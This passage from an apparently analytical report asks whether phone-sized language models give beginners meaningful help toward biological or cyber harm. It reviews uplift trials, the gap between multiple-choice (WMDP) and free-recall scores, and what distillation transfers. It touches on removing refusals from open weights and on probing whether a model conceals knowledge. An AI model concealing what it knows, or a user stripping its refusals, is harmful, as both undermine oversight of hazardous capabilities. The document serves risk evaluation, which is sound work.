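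The AI group did no better than the internet group on one of the eight sets, a long virology design problem (53% versus 58%). Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper behind the problem, and they suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage, which would otherwise have come from finding the right literature. The result is only suggestive, because some models refused to help and the participants' instructions accidentally omitted a section. If this explanation is right, it weakens the idea that a phone-sized model can make up for missing facts by reasoning about documents the user supplies, since the much larger models in this study did not improve scores once people had the paper.

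The two large studies used many of the same models in the same year, but only one found a clear benefit. Hands-on work is the obvious difference between them, as the fourth view predicts, but there are others. Laboratory tasks take weeks, and an early mistake spoils every later step, whereas most test questions don't depend on each other.

### What the trials imply for a phone

All these trials used large commercial models that run in data centres, and no published trial appears to have given people a phone-sized one. The results therefore provide at most an indirect upper limit on how much a phone-sized model helps beginners. If it helps them no more than the best models of mid-2025 did, it probably makes them no more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task.

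That assumption is reasonable for stored facts but less safe for reasoning, because the best three-billion-parameter models of 2026 match much larger ones at mathematics. The limit also applies only to people with internet access, since everyone in the trial had it. There is no matching lower limit, because a small model's confident guesses could leave a beginner worse off than a search engine would.

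A future trial could test this directly. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, puts the cost of the 153-person trial at $1.9 million and says adding another model would be simple. A separate group for a phone-sized model would still need more participants.

### Later models, experts and coding agents

One reply to the fourth view is that the trials are out of date, but after seeing the results the forecasters expected only slow change. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated the models the first time and may have overcorrected. Beginners may also get better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work, although people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

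METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and tightening a model's safeguards if the results are worrying. This works for a model in a data centre but not for one whose weights people have already copied, so a developer of phone-sized models would need the evidence before release.

A second reply is that trials should test experts in neighbouring disciplines rather than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that such experts may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge. They already have practical skills and can recognise a bad answer, so they might get more from a model than a beginner can. This may not hold for phone-sized models, because these experts often need specialist detail that small models mostly lack. No published laboratory trial seems to have measured uplift for experts.

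Coding agents, models that write and run programs over many steps, could also operate specialised biological software for people who don't know how to. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on seven leading models. Many scored about 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project, and most couldn't operate the tools consistently. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report that an AI engineer with no biology background used an agent to adapt one such tool in a weekend. They conclude that physical checks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, now matter more, which is close to what the fourth view recommends.

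Automation could eventually weaken the hands-on barrier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the instruments. The person making the request needs less skill, but people built the laboratory and still stock and repair it. For now, anyone who wants to use such a laboratory must own one or get past its owners.

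### Choosing a baseline

Uplift depends on what a person would use otherwise. The trials compare AI with web search, which is the right baseline for testing whether a model is useful at all. To judge how much risk a phone-sized model adds, it is often better to compare it with a larger open model that the same person could download.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 amateurs can restore an old clock using web search. Adding a phone-sized model raises that to 24, and adding a larger open model instead raises it to 30. The phone-sized model therefore adds 4 successes compared with web search alone. But if 90 of the 100 could get the larger model and would prefer it, the phone-sized one makes a difference only to the other 10, adding 0.4 successes on average. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever a better model is free and easy to run.

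Models more capable than phone-sized ones are also free. AISI found that the best open models in mid-2026 were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. People can also rent open models cheaply. Running one of AISI's long simulated intrusions with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost an estimated $1.19 at the developer's advertised price. Because nobody can recall a model after its release, the capability available to the public can hardly fall.

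The comparison does less to shrink the added risk in three situations:

- **No connection.** Someone who is offline has no web search either, so the alternative to a phone-sized model may be a few books. This matters less for a long project, since a person who plans ahead can download a larger model, or the relevant papers, before going offline.
- **No suitable hardware.** At four bits per parameter, a 120-billion-parameter model takes up about 60 GB, far more than a phone or an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. Google's 25-billion-parameter Gemma 4 needs about 13 GB, so for anyone with a good laptop, the gap between the phone-sized model and the best alternative is still wide.
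- **No wish to be seen.** Search engines and hosted models can keep records of what people ask. A model on a phone needn't, and if it came with the phone, its owner doesn't even have to download it. A larger open model is just as private once it runs on its owner's machine, so the advantage is greatest for people who have only a phone.

Privacy helps someone planning a biological attack less than someone planning a cyberattack, because even a person who hides every question they ask a model still has to buy equipment and materials, and the sellers can notice. Someone attacking a computer network may need only the device the model runs on.

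## Whether multiple-choice scores show knowledge a model can produce

WMDP scores are the main evidence that small models already contain enough hazardous knowledge to be a concern, but picking the right option from four shows only recognition. Someone using a model for a real task usually has no options to give it, so the model must produce the answer itself, which is called free recall. Free recall is harder, so a score in the sixties probably overstates how much of this knowledge a phone-sized model could produce for a user. The size of the overstatement matters, as does whether it is larger for small models than for large ones.

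### One question asked three ways

Suppose a test on watches asks why a mechanical watch often runs fast after a night on top of a loudspeaker, and offers four options:

- A. The oil dries out.
- B. The balance spring becomes magnetised, so its coils stick together and it behaves like a shorter spring.
- C. The mainspring gets stronger.
- D. The hands get lighter.

A model can get this question right without knowing the answer. It can rule out the oil and the hands, because a loudspeaker has no obvious effect on either, and then guess between the other two. It can pick the longest option, because test writers often word the right answer more carefully than the wrong ones. It can even answer correctly without seeing the question, because B is the only option that sounds like a fact about watches. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) cites education research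 in which students' written answers revealed that they had also solved multiple-choice questions without fully understanding them.

A cloze test hides the options from the model. A program adds each of the four answers to the question in turn and calculates how probable the model finds it:

score = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, and each *p* is the probability the model gives to one of those tokens after reading the question and the answer's earlier tokens. Dividing by *n* keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The model can no longer compare the options, but the highest score still selects one of four answers, so random guessing scores 25%.

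In an open-answer test, the model is given only the question and writes its own answer. A person or another model then compares that answer with the correct one. Guessing scores close to zero, unless the question has only a few plausible answers.

### What shortcuts are worth on WMDP

Picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, and models can also use other clues in the options. O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B) only the answer options, without the questions, and they scored between 50% and 55%. Llama 3.3 scored highest, although its training data reportedly ends three months before WMDP came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

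All three models got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right. If all three had guessed at random, the expected number would be about 20. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and call the remaining 868 the robust set.

This probably also removes some questions that test knowledge. In the watch example, B is the only true statement of the four, and picking it may require some knowledge of watches. Scores on the robust set may therefore be a little too low.

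Other multiple-choice benchmarks share WMDP's weakness. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. Without this training, it still scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. A phone-sized model is evidently large enough to exploit patterns in the options, though it may not rely on them when it can also see the question.

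For the cloze test, O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 questions that don't work without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. Removing them left 1,076 questions. The table gives scores for seven models, including one that O'Brien and colleagues trained on unfiltered data. The last two columns show how much of each model's score above 25% is lost on the harder sets.

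| Model | All questions | Robust set | Cloze set | Lost on robust set | Lost on cloze set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 | 24% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.9 | 53.7 | 38.1 | 26% | 66% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9B model | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 35% | 59% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 58.3 | 42.9 | 21% | 58% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 66.4 | 56.5 | 45.4 | 24% | 51% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6 | 61.4 | 49.8 | 18% | 44% |
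| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 | 16% | 55% |

Scores fall only moderately on the robust set, so most of these models' WMDP performance doesn't come from the most obvious shortcuts. Scores fall much more on the cloze set. After correction for guessing, Gemma 3 4B Instruct answers about 52% of the questions when it is given the options but only 17% on the cloze set. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct drops from 63% to 28%.

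The missing 197 questions explain little of this drop. Even if Gemma 3 4B Instruct had answered all of them correctly, its multiple-choice score on the remaining questions would still be 57%, 19 points above its cloze score.

### Whether small models lose more

The fairest comparison in the table is between the two assistants, Gemma 3 4B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Gemma, the smaller model, loses a larger share of its above-chance score than Llama on both the robust set (26% against 16%) and the cloze set (66% against 55%). On the cloze set, however, both models fall by about 26 percentage points, and Gemma loses a larger share because its above-chance score was lower to begin with.

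It is also doubtful that size is the cause. Tulu 3 8B shares a base model with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and differs only in its later training, yet it loses 44% on the cloze set. The gap between these two 8B models is as wide as the gap between Gemma and Llama. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall rose with the logarithm of size across 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, but that Llama models did consistently better than the trend and Gemma models did worse. Comparing a small Gemma with a larger Llama therefore exaggerates the effect of size.

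Better evidence comes from a study of harmless facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes of Gemma 3 on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the name of the bassist who helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia passage leading up to the answer and had it finish the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task.

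Four short questions tested whether the model could recall the fact without the passage. Two named the band and asked for the bassist, and the other two did the reverse. The model had to answer each question correctly more than half the time.

| Gemma 3 model | Facts stored | Facts stored and recalled | Share of stored facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 14% | 1% | 6% |
| 4B | 43% | 10% | 24% |
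| 12B | 64% | 24% | 37% |
| 27B | 76% | 36% | 47% |

The 4B model stores more than half as many of these facts as the 27B model but recalls less than a third as many. A test that gives the model a lot of help will therefore make a small model look closer to a large one than it is in use. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since passing all four questions is much harder than passing one of two tasks, and this probably hurts weaker models most. Calderon and colleagues emphasise that larger models still fail to recall much of what they store.

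Their multiple-choice results show that a model can choose the right answer from a list even when it can't recall it unaided. Without options, 12 of the 13 models they tested did worse on questions that reversed the order in which Wikipedia gives the fact, such as naming a band when given its bassist. With options, the reversed questions were no harder, and they were easier for nine models.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes a similar pattern in commercial systems. Six models answered the same news questions with five options and with none. Removing the options lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about 22%, compared with 11% to 15% for the other models with published figures. The questions came from a single day, and the stronger models seem to have done well by finding the right news reports, so the results are better evidence of how options help a weak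 model than of what any of the models had stored.

### Why the cloze test can mislead

A cloze test can underestimate what a model knows. For the watch question, a model might assign a high probability to "magnetism makes the coils cling together", which is correct but isn't one of the four options. The test's own wording of the correct answer could then score lower than "the oil dries out", which is wrong but a common phrase. Many WMDP questions also rely on their options to show what kind of answer is needed. Without the options, a model may assign more probability to a different kind of answer and little to any of the four.

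The cloze test also gives the model no room to reason before it answers. Chandak and colleagues measured how much this can matter using difficult mathematics problems, for which a program can reliably check written answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, they measured how well each type of test agreed with the checked answers, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26 and the cloze test 0.07. Recalling a fact takes much less reasoning than solving a mathematics problem, so a cloze test of biology is probably more accurate than this, but it isn't a precise measure of what a model knows.

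In another way, the cloze test is too easy. The correct answer only has to be more probable than three others, whereas in free recall it has to be more probable than anything else the model might write. A model that assigns the right year for a watch a slightly higher probability than three wrong ones may still answer with a wrong year that wasn't among the options.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) showed that the gap between ranking an answer and writing it can be wide. The researchers asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and had each model answer every question 1,000 times. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from the model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the classifier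 ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it.

Open-answer tests can therefore miss knowledge that is in the weights, which is the best defence of relying on WMDP scores. Such knowledge can be useful to someone who has already narrowed down the possibilities. For example, a model that recognises the right grade of oil can help a repairer choose between four bottles, but it can't help one who doesn't know which oils exist. The effect also varies a lot between models. Gekhman and colleagues measured 57% more knowledge inside Gemma 2 9B than its outputs showed, but only 14% more inside Llama 3 8B.

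### Open answers from small models

Small models get few difficult questions right when they have to write their own answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as health, law, software engineering and science. The questions are meant to require expert knowledge. Qwen3.5 4B scored 12.8%, compared with 39% for the best models when the test launched in November 2025.

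On WMDP's biology questions, by contrast, Phi-3-mini scored about three-quarters as high as GPT-4 after correction for guessing. The two comparisons involve different models and subjects, and AA-Omniscience is harder by design. They are still consistent with Calderon and colleagues' finding that small models fall further behind when they have to produce answers. Models of two to four billion parameters show the same weakness on Bojie Li's open questions about obscure facts.

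Large models can also score much lower on open-answer biology tests than on WMDP, as Amazon's Nova Premier did when Krishna and colleagues tested it on BioLP-Bench. But BioLP-Bench involves finding mistakes in lab procedures, which takes more reasoning than recalling a fact, so the drop can't show how much WMDP's answer options alone helped the model.

Chandak and colleagues isolated that effect by asking models the same science questions with and without answer options. They used 126 questions from GPQA Diamond that human graders judged clear without the options and limited to one right answer. Without the options, scores fell by over 20%, and the best model reached only 60%.

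### Refusal and ignorance

A model may also fail an open question because its training makes it decline to answer. It can't decline in multiple-choice and cloze tests that read its probabilities directly, since these always yield a choice. Refusals could therefore explain some of the difference when a model does well on WMDP and badly on open questions about the same subject. This is most likely for hazardous topics, which developers often train models to avoid.

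Refusals don't explain the low cloze scores. The base version of Gemma 3 4B, which was not trained as an assistant, scored 36% on the cloze set, slightly less than the Instruct version.

Refusals distort open-answer tests, even on harmless subjects. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a correct basic description of 38.8% of the people, places and other entities in its questions. Gemma gave a wrong description 58.7% of the time and Llama only 30%, because Llama declined far more often. The model gpt-oss-20b declined 56% of the questions. Counting only correct answers would make Llama and Gemma look identical and might understate gpt-oss-20b's knowledge.

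Very small models can be especially erratic. In the *Know2Guess* (2026) tests, 67% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses looked like refusals on policy grounds. Qwen3-8B declined 36% of the questions it was supposed to answer. A model that declines a question may also be unable to answer it.

The distinction between refusing and not knowing matters because anyone with a copy of the weights can usually train a model to stop refusing, but adding missing knowledge is harder. Researchers can tell the two apart by testing a base model or by examining an assistant model's internal activity. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes an internal test for open questions. The method collects the model's answers under different instructions, feeds each one back, and measures how strongly the model's internal activity represents it as correct. A strong signal for one answer suggests the model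 is concealing knowledge, while weak signals for all of them suggest it lacks that knowledge.

### A test that would settle the matter

For Google's large models, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes both multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects and open-ended ones that experts in the field assessed. For the small open models Google released that year, the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions only multiple-choice questions, and concludes that the models' knowledge of these subjects is low. As with WMDP, a low score is reasonable grounds for clearing a model if the questions were well chosen, but a high score, such as Gemma 3 4B's on WMDP, is much less informative.

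Researchers could test whether multiple-choice scores reflect knowledge a model can produce by giving the same questions, with and without answer options, to several sizes of one model family, such as Gemma 3 at 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They would first have to rewrite many of the questions. Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of the questions in their two science and academic tests because they were unclear without the options or had several right answers. The test should also include harmless questions about equally rare facts. If a model did much worse on the hazardous questions, refusals or filtered training data would be a likelier cause than its size.

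Experts who don't know which model wrote an answer would mark it as correct, wrong or declined. With 500 questions and four models, they would have 2,000 answers to grade. Chandak and colleagues' graders needed a little over a minute per answer, which suggests about 35 to 40 hours of work per grader. A model could do most of the grading, and experts would then need to check only a sample. When given the correct answer, even Qwen3-4B agreed with human graders almost as well as they agreed with each other.

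The researchers would also need to know how well a model can score by guessing when the questions have no answer options. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) uses a baseline that gives the most common answer to every question of a given type, such as the same country for every citizenship question. A small model that scores no higher than this baseline has probably learned what answers usually look like but little about the particular case.

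If rare facts don't fit in small models, the open-answer score should fall steeply from 27 billion to 4 billion parameters, most steeply on the rarest facts, while the multiple-choice score falls only slightly. If WMDP scores are a fair guide to usable knowledge, both scores should fall by similar proportions once the multiple-choice score is corrected for guessing. Calderon and colleagues' results for Wikipedia facts look more like the first pattern but don't show whether it holds for the specialist literature.

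## Whether distillation passes on rare facts

A phone-sized model has room for the rare facts of a narrow field, but it holds them only if it learned them in training. Apple and other companies now train small models by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". *Distilled Pretraining* (Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja, 2025) lists Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma as model families pretrained with distillation. A student distilled from a very large model could hold more specialist biology than other models of its size if it learns its teacher's obscure facts along with its skills, but it could hold less if imitation is a poor way to learn such facts.

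### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

In logit distillation, teacher and student read the same text. At each position, both compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A formula turns these scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit for token *i*, and *T* is a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature evens them out, so that less likely tokens count for more. The training program then measures how far the student's probabilities, *q*, are from the teacher's, *p*:

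*L* = *T*² Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

The sum is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and large when the student gives very little probability to a token that the teacher rates as likely. The factor *T*² keeps the adjustments about the same size at any temperature. The program adjusts the student's parameters to reduce *L*, leaves the teacher's unchanged, and moves on to the next token. Developers usually blend this with ordinary training on the actual next token. Lu and Liu (2026) found in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* that a blend generally works better than imitation alone.

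Suppose a document contains the sentence "The museum dates from 1887", and the teacher and student are each predicting the next token after "from". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that only four years are possible, each a single token. The table shows the probabilities that the teacher and two hypothetical students assign to each year.

| Year | Teacher | Teacher at temperature 2 | Student with the wrong year | Student with the right year |
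|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 (correct) | 60% | 42% | 10% | 97% |
| 1878 | 20% | 24% | 10% | 1% |
| 1888 | 10% | 17% | 10% | 1% |
| 1897 | 10% | 17% | 70% | 1% |

Ordinary training uses only the fact that 1887 came next. It pushes the student's probability for 1887 toward 100% and treats 1878 as no better an answer than 1650. A student that matches the teacher's probabilities also learns that the museum is probably late Victorian, that 1878 is the most likely alternative, and that 1887 is somewhat uncertain.

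But the student's target for the right year is now 60%. At a temperature of 1, the divergence is 1.47 bits for the student with the wrong year and 1.11 bits for the one with the right year, so being right lowers it by only 0.36 bits. Under ordinary training, the second student's loss would be close to zero. Imitation alone would make that student less sure of a correct answer. A higher temperature doesn't change this, because the program softens both models' probabilities, and a student that matches the teacher perfectly still ends up at 60%. A student that always writes its most likely token would still answer correctly at 60%. Problems begin with facts to which the teacher itself gives a low probability.

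Sequence distillation gives the student only the teacher's text, not its probabilities. If the teacher always writes its most likely token, it writes 1887 in every passage about the museum, and the student's target is back at 100%. If the teacher instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it writes a wrong year in about four passages out of ten. But if the teacher always wrote its most likely token and gave 1878 a slightly higher probability than 1887, it would write 1878 in every passage, and the student would learn the mistake as firmly as it would have learned the fact.

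Developers who can't see the teacher's probabilities, for instance because they reach it through a paid service, usually use sequence distillation. The choice of method may make little difference to general ability. When Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter student as an assistant on their full dataset, it averaged 50.5 on five tests after sequence distillation and 51.5 after a method that uses the teacher's probabilities. None of those tests measured free recall of obscure facts.

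### Reasons to expect transfer and reasons to doubt it

The best reason to expect transfer is that the teacher's probabilities can contain information about a fact that the text leaves out. Suppose an article says "The museum dates from the reign of Queen Victoria". After "from", the teacher may still give some probability to 1887. Ordinary training on this sentence teaches the student nothing about the exact year, but logit distillation gives it a weak extra exposure to the date. Since rare facts appear only a few times and small models seem to learn less from each exposure, these extra exposures could matter. This effect follows from how the method works, but it is unclear how much difference it makes in practice.

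A richer signal doesn't increase the student's capacity, though. *TAID* (Shing, Misaki and colleagues, 2025) describes how a student may be too small to copy its teacher's probabilities. With the standard divergence, it may then spread its own too widely to cover everything the teacher rates as likely. In the museum example, it might assign about 30% to each of three years. Some developers swap *p* and *q* in the formula to prevent this, but the student may then concentrate on the answers the teacher rates most likely and drop the others.

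A much larger teacher can produce a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) presents simplified cases in which the student's error follows a U shape, falling and then rising as the teacher gets stronger. Distilling from the very largest models may therefore not be the way to get the most facts into a phone-sized model.

The distillation text also limits transfer. If no document in it mentions the museum, the teacher never predicts the museum's founding year, even if it could do so accurately. In sequence distillation, the prompts limit transfer in the same way, so a student trained only on its teacher's solutions to mathematics problems will learn very little about museums.

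Developers can also lose rare facts through the way they store the teacher's probabilities. Running a large teacher throughout training is slow, so some developers run it once and save its output. Saving all of the probabilities is impractical, since Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, calculate that they would take up 128 petabytes for a trillion tokens with Llama 3's vocabulary. The obvious shortcut is to save only the likeliest tokens at each position, perhaps the top twelve. If the correct year is the teacher's thirteenth choice, the saved record gives it a probability of zero, and distillation trains the student to treat it as impossible.

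Anshumann and colleagues tested this with 300-million-parameter students and a 3-billion-parameter teacher. They measured prediction error on ordinary text, where lower is better. The error was 2.81 without distillation and 2.75 with the teacher's full probabilities. Saving only the teacher's 12 most probable tokens raised it to 2.87, and saving the top 50 gave 2.80. Part of the added error came from the student becoming overconfident in the saved tokens, rather than from the loss of rare ones. When they instead saved about 12 tokens chosen at random in proportion to their probability, so that rare tokens were sometimes included, the error returned to 2.75.

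A developer who checks only standard test scores could miss this problem. In a larger run, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on the top 12 choices saved from an 8-billion-parameter teacher predicted text worse than an undistilled student (an error of 2.50 against 2.37) but scored higher on standard tests (56.6 against 55.6).

### Passages that models can recite

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, examined what memorised text passes from a teacher model to its student. Their teacher was a 12-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open model family, which they trained further on a million web passages. They trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same passages, one in the ordinary way and the other by logit distillation at a temperature of 2. To test for memorisation, they gave each model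 50 tokens from a passage and checked whether the next 50 it produced matched the original exactly.

The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the ordinarily trained small model 0.17%, and the distilled small model (the student) 0.07%. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model had not, the student had memorised only 18, or 0.9%. The student had memorised 706 passages, and both other models had also memorised 676 of them. These tended to be predictable, so a file-compression program could shrink them a lot.

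Borkar and colleagues found the same ordering in two other model families. They also ran a smaller test closer to pretraining, in which the student continued training from an unfinished version of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table shows the percentage of passages each model memorised.

| Teacher and small model | Teacher | Ordinary training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B and 1.4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
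| OLMo-2 7B and 1B | 8.90 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 8B and 1.7B | 3.45 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Pythia 12B and 2.8B, pretraining text | 1.57 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

In the last of these tests, the student read the passages five times and the ordinary model read them only once, yet the student memorised less than a quarter as many. However, inheritance from the teacher was not always as rare as in the main test. Of the passages the Qwen student memorised, 27% were ones its teacher had memorised and the ordinary model had not.

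Their explanation resembles the museum example. Ordinary training pushes a small model to predict the exact next token even in text that is hard for it to predict, so it memorises some of that text. Distillation lets the student stay uncertain when it can't match the teacher.

Sequence distillation passed on more of what the teacher had memorised than logit distillation did. Borkar and colleagues had the teacher continue each passage from its first 50 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token, and trained another small model on the results. This student memorised 0.07% of the passages overall, the same as with logit distillation, but its total included 50 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary model had not, compared with 18 for logit distillation. A likely reason is that when the teacher recites a passage, that passage becomes part of the student's training text.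 If rare facts behave the same way, a teacher's written answers would pass them on better than its probabilities would, provided somebody prompts the teacher for those facts.

These results concern the memorisation of word-for-word text, mostly in fine-tuning, rather than factual recall. A model may know when a museum opened but be unable to recite any page about it, or recite a copyright notice that contains nothing useful. The passages that the students did memorise were also unusually predictable, unlike a rare fact such as the lift angle of a rare watch. Still, the study makes it less plausible that a student absorbs whatever its teacher has stored, because the students did not memorise most of what the teacher's size had allowed it to memorise.

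### Factual recall with and without distillation

A fair test of distillation compares students of the same size trained on the same text. Lu and Liu did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters. The best teacher was the same size as the student but had trained on six times as much text, and it improved average accuracy by 4.3% over ordinary pretraining. An 8-billion-parameter teacher that had trained on just as much text gave an improvement of only 2.8%.

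Even a teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student improved the student's accuracy by 1.5%, though it could have had few facts to add. A higher score after distillation is therefore weak evidence that distillation passed on the teacher's facts. Also, none of Lu and Liu's 15 accuracy tests required the student to produce facts without answer options.

He, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested free recall in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*. They used OLMo-2, which has public training data and intermediate versions, and a student of about 1.5 billion parameters. When they trained this student from scratch on 100 billion tokens, a moderate amount of logit distillation improved both its reasoning and its recall.

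The result changed when the researchers took a version of the student already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 60 billion tokens of selected text, a stage developers call mid-training. The table compares ordinary training with an even blend of ordinary training and distillation. The first three tests are factual questions without answer options, MMLU is multiple-choice, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

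| Test | Before mid-training | Ordinary training | Distilled from 7B teacher | Distilled from 13B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.5 | 56.7 | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Natural Questions | 21.0 | 25.5 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| SimpleQA | 8.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| MMLU | 26.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 | 47.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.2 | 40.4 | 57.8 | 52.7 |

On TriviaQA, ordinary training added 4.2 points and distillation from the 7-billion-parameter teacher added 1.4. The gaps on the other two recall tests are small and could be chance. The distilled students did much better at mathematics and better on MMLU, even though they recalled fewer facts. Distillation could likewise raise a small model's WMDP score without helping it produce more of the facts.

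He and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to the teacher's uncertainty about the facts. They sorted the factual questions into five equal groups by how widely the teacher's probabilities were spread at the start of the answer. By the end of ordinary pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the group with the least teacher uncertainty and 5% of those in the group with the most. The facts left to learn in mid-training were therefore mostly ones on which the teacher was also uncertain.

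For such facts, the teacher's probabilities give the student little help. At a temperature of 1, and treating the answer as a single token, the strength of the pull towards the correct answer is

1 − *q* in ordinary training, and *p* − *q* in distillation,

where *p* and *q* are now the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the correct answer. For the museum, with the teacher at 60% and the student at 10%, the pulls are 0.9 and 0.5. For a more obscure museum, with the teacher at 5% and the student at 2%, they are 0.98 and 0.03. If the student passes 5%, distillation starts to pull it back down. In the group of facts where the teacher was least sure, He and colleagues calculated that an even blend pulled about half as hard as ordinary training. In other words, the distillation half of the blend contributed almost nothing.

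The same pattern appeared when the student started from random parameters. Distillation improved recall only for the two groups of facts where the teacher's confidence was highest. This is the most direct evidence so far on rare facts, and it suggests that distillation improves a student's recall of well-known facts but does little for obscure ones.

But which facts count as obscure depends on the teacher. The teachers in He and colleagues' study had at most 13 billion parameters, and a model as large as Gemini can presumably predict with confidence many facts that those teachers could not. A phone-sized student might learn some of those facts more easily from such a teacher than from text alone, unless the gap in capacity between the two models cancels the benefit. Results from a 1-billion-parameter student and a 13-billion-parameter teacher can't show whether a much larger teacher would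 help.

The loss of recall also shrank once He and colleagues trained the models as assistants. The ordinarily trained student forgot more at this stage than the distilled students did. Its TriviaQA score fell to 53.3, while theirs finished at 51.9 and 54.1. He and colleagues also tried a selective method, distilling only on the fifth of tokens where the teacher was surest and using ordinary training on the rest. After mid-training, this recovered only about a quarter of the lost recall. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, the three recall tests averaged 30.3 for ordinary training, 29.0 for standard distillation and 29.3 for the selective method. However, the selective method improved mathematics more than standard distillation did, and after training as assistants its students recalled slightly more than the ordinarily trained one.

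Distillation may make a model less able to use missing facts that people supply themselves. Goyal and colleagues report that distilled pretraining weakens in-context learning, the ability to learn something new from the prompt, especially when it relies on finding an earlier match in the text and copying what followed it. A distilled model could therefore be somewhat worse at using a service sheet that someone pastes in, although reading one takes more than copying.

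### The comparison still to be made

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how well distilled and undistilled students recall rare technical facts. TriviaQA and the other recall tests measure general knowledge, and a three-point gap there could accompany a much larger or smaller one in a specialist field. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that distillation studies usually report the scores a student keeps and seldom what it loses, and lists rare cases among the losses.

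Scores for finished models don't show whether distillation passes on rare facts. On Bojie Li's third tier of obscure questions, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, both from families that use distillation, scored near the middle of the range for models of their size, so distillation evidently hasn't made them exceptional at recalling such facts. But their training text differs from that of the other models, and nobody outside the companies can say how they would have scored without distillation.

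A controlled experiment could use invented facts, such as the lift angles and part numbers of watch movements that never existed. Researchers would mix several thousand of them into a teacher's training text, each appearing ten, a hundred or a thousand times. They would train two students of about three billion parameters on the same documents, one in the ordinary way and one by logit distillation. They would train a third student on text written by the teacher. The students' documents would include some of the invented facts. For the others, the documents would mention the watch movement but not its lift angle.

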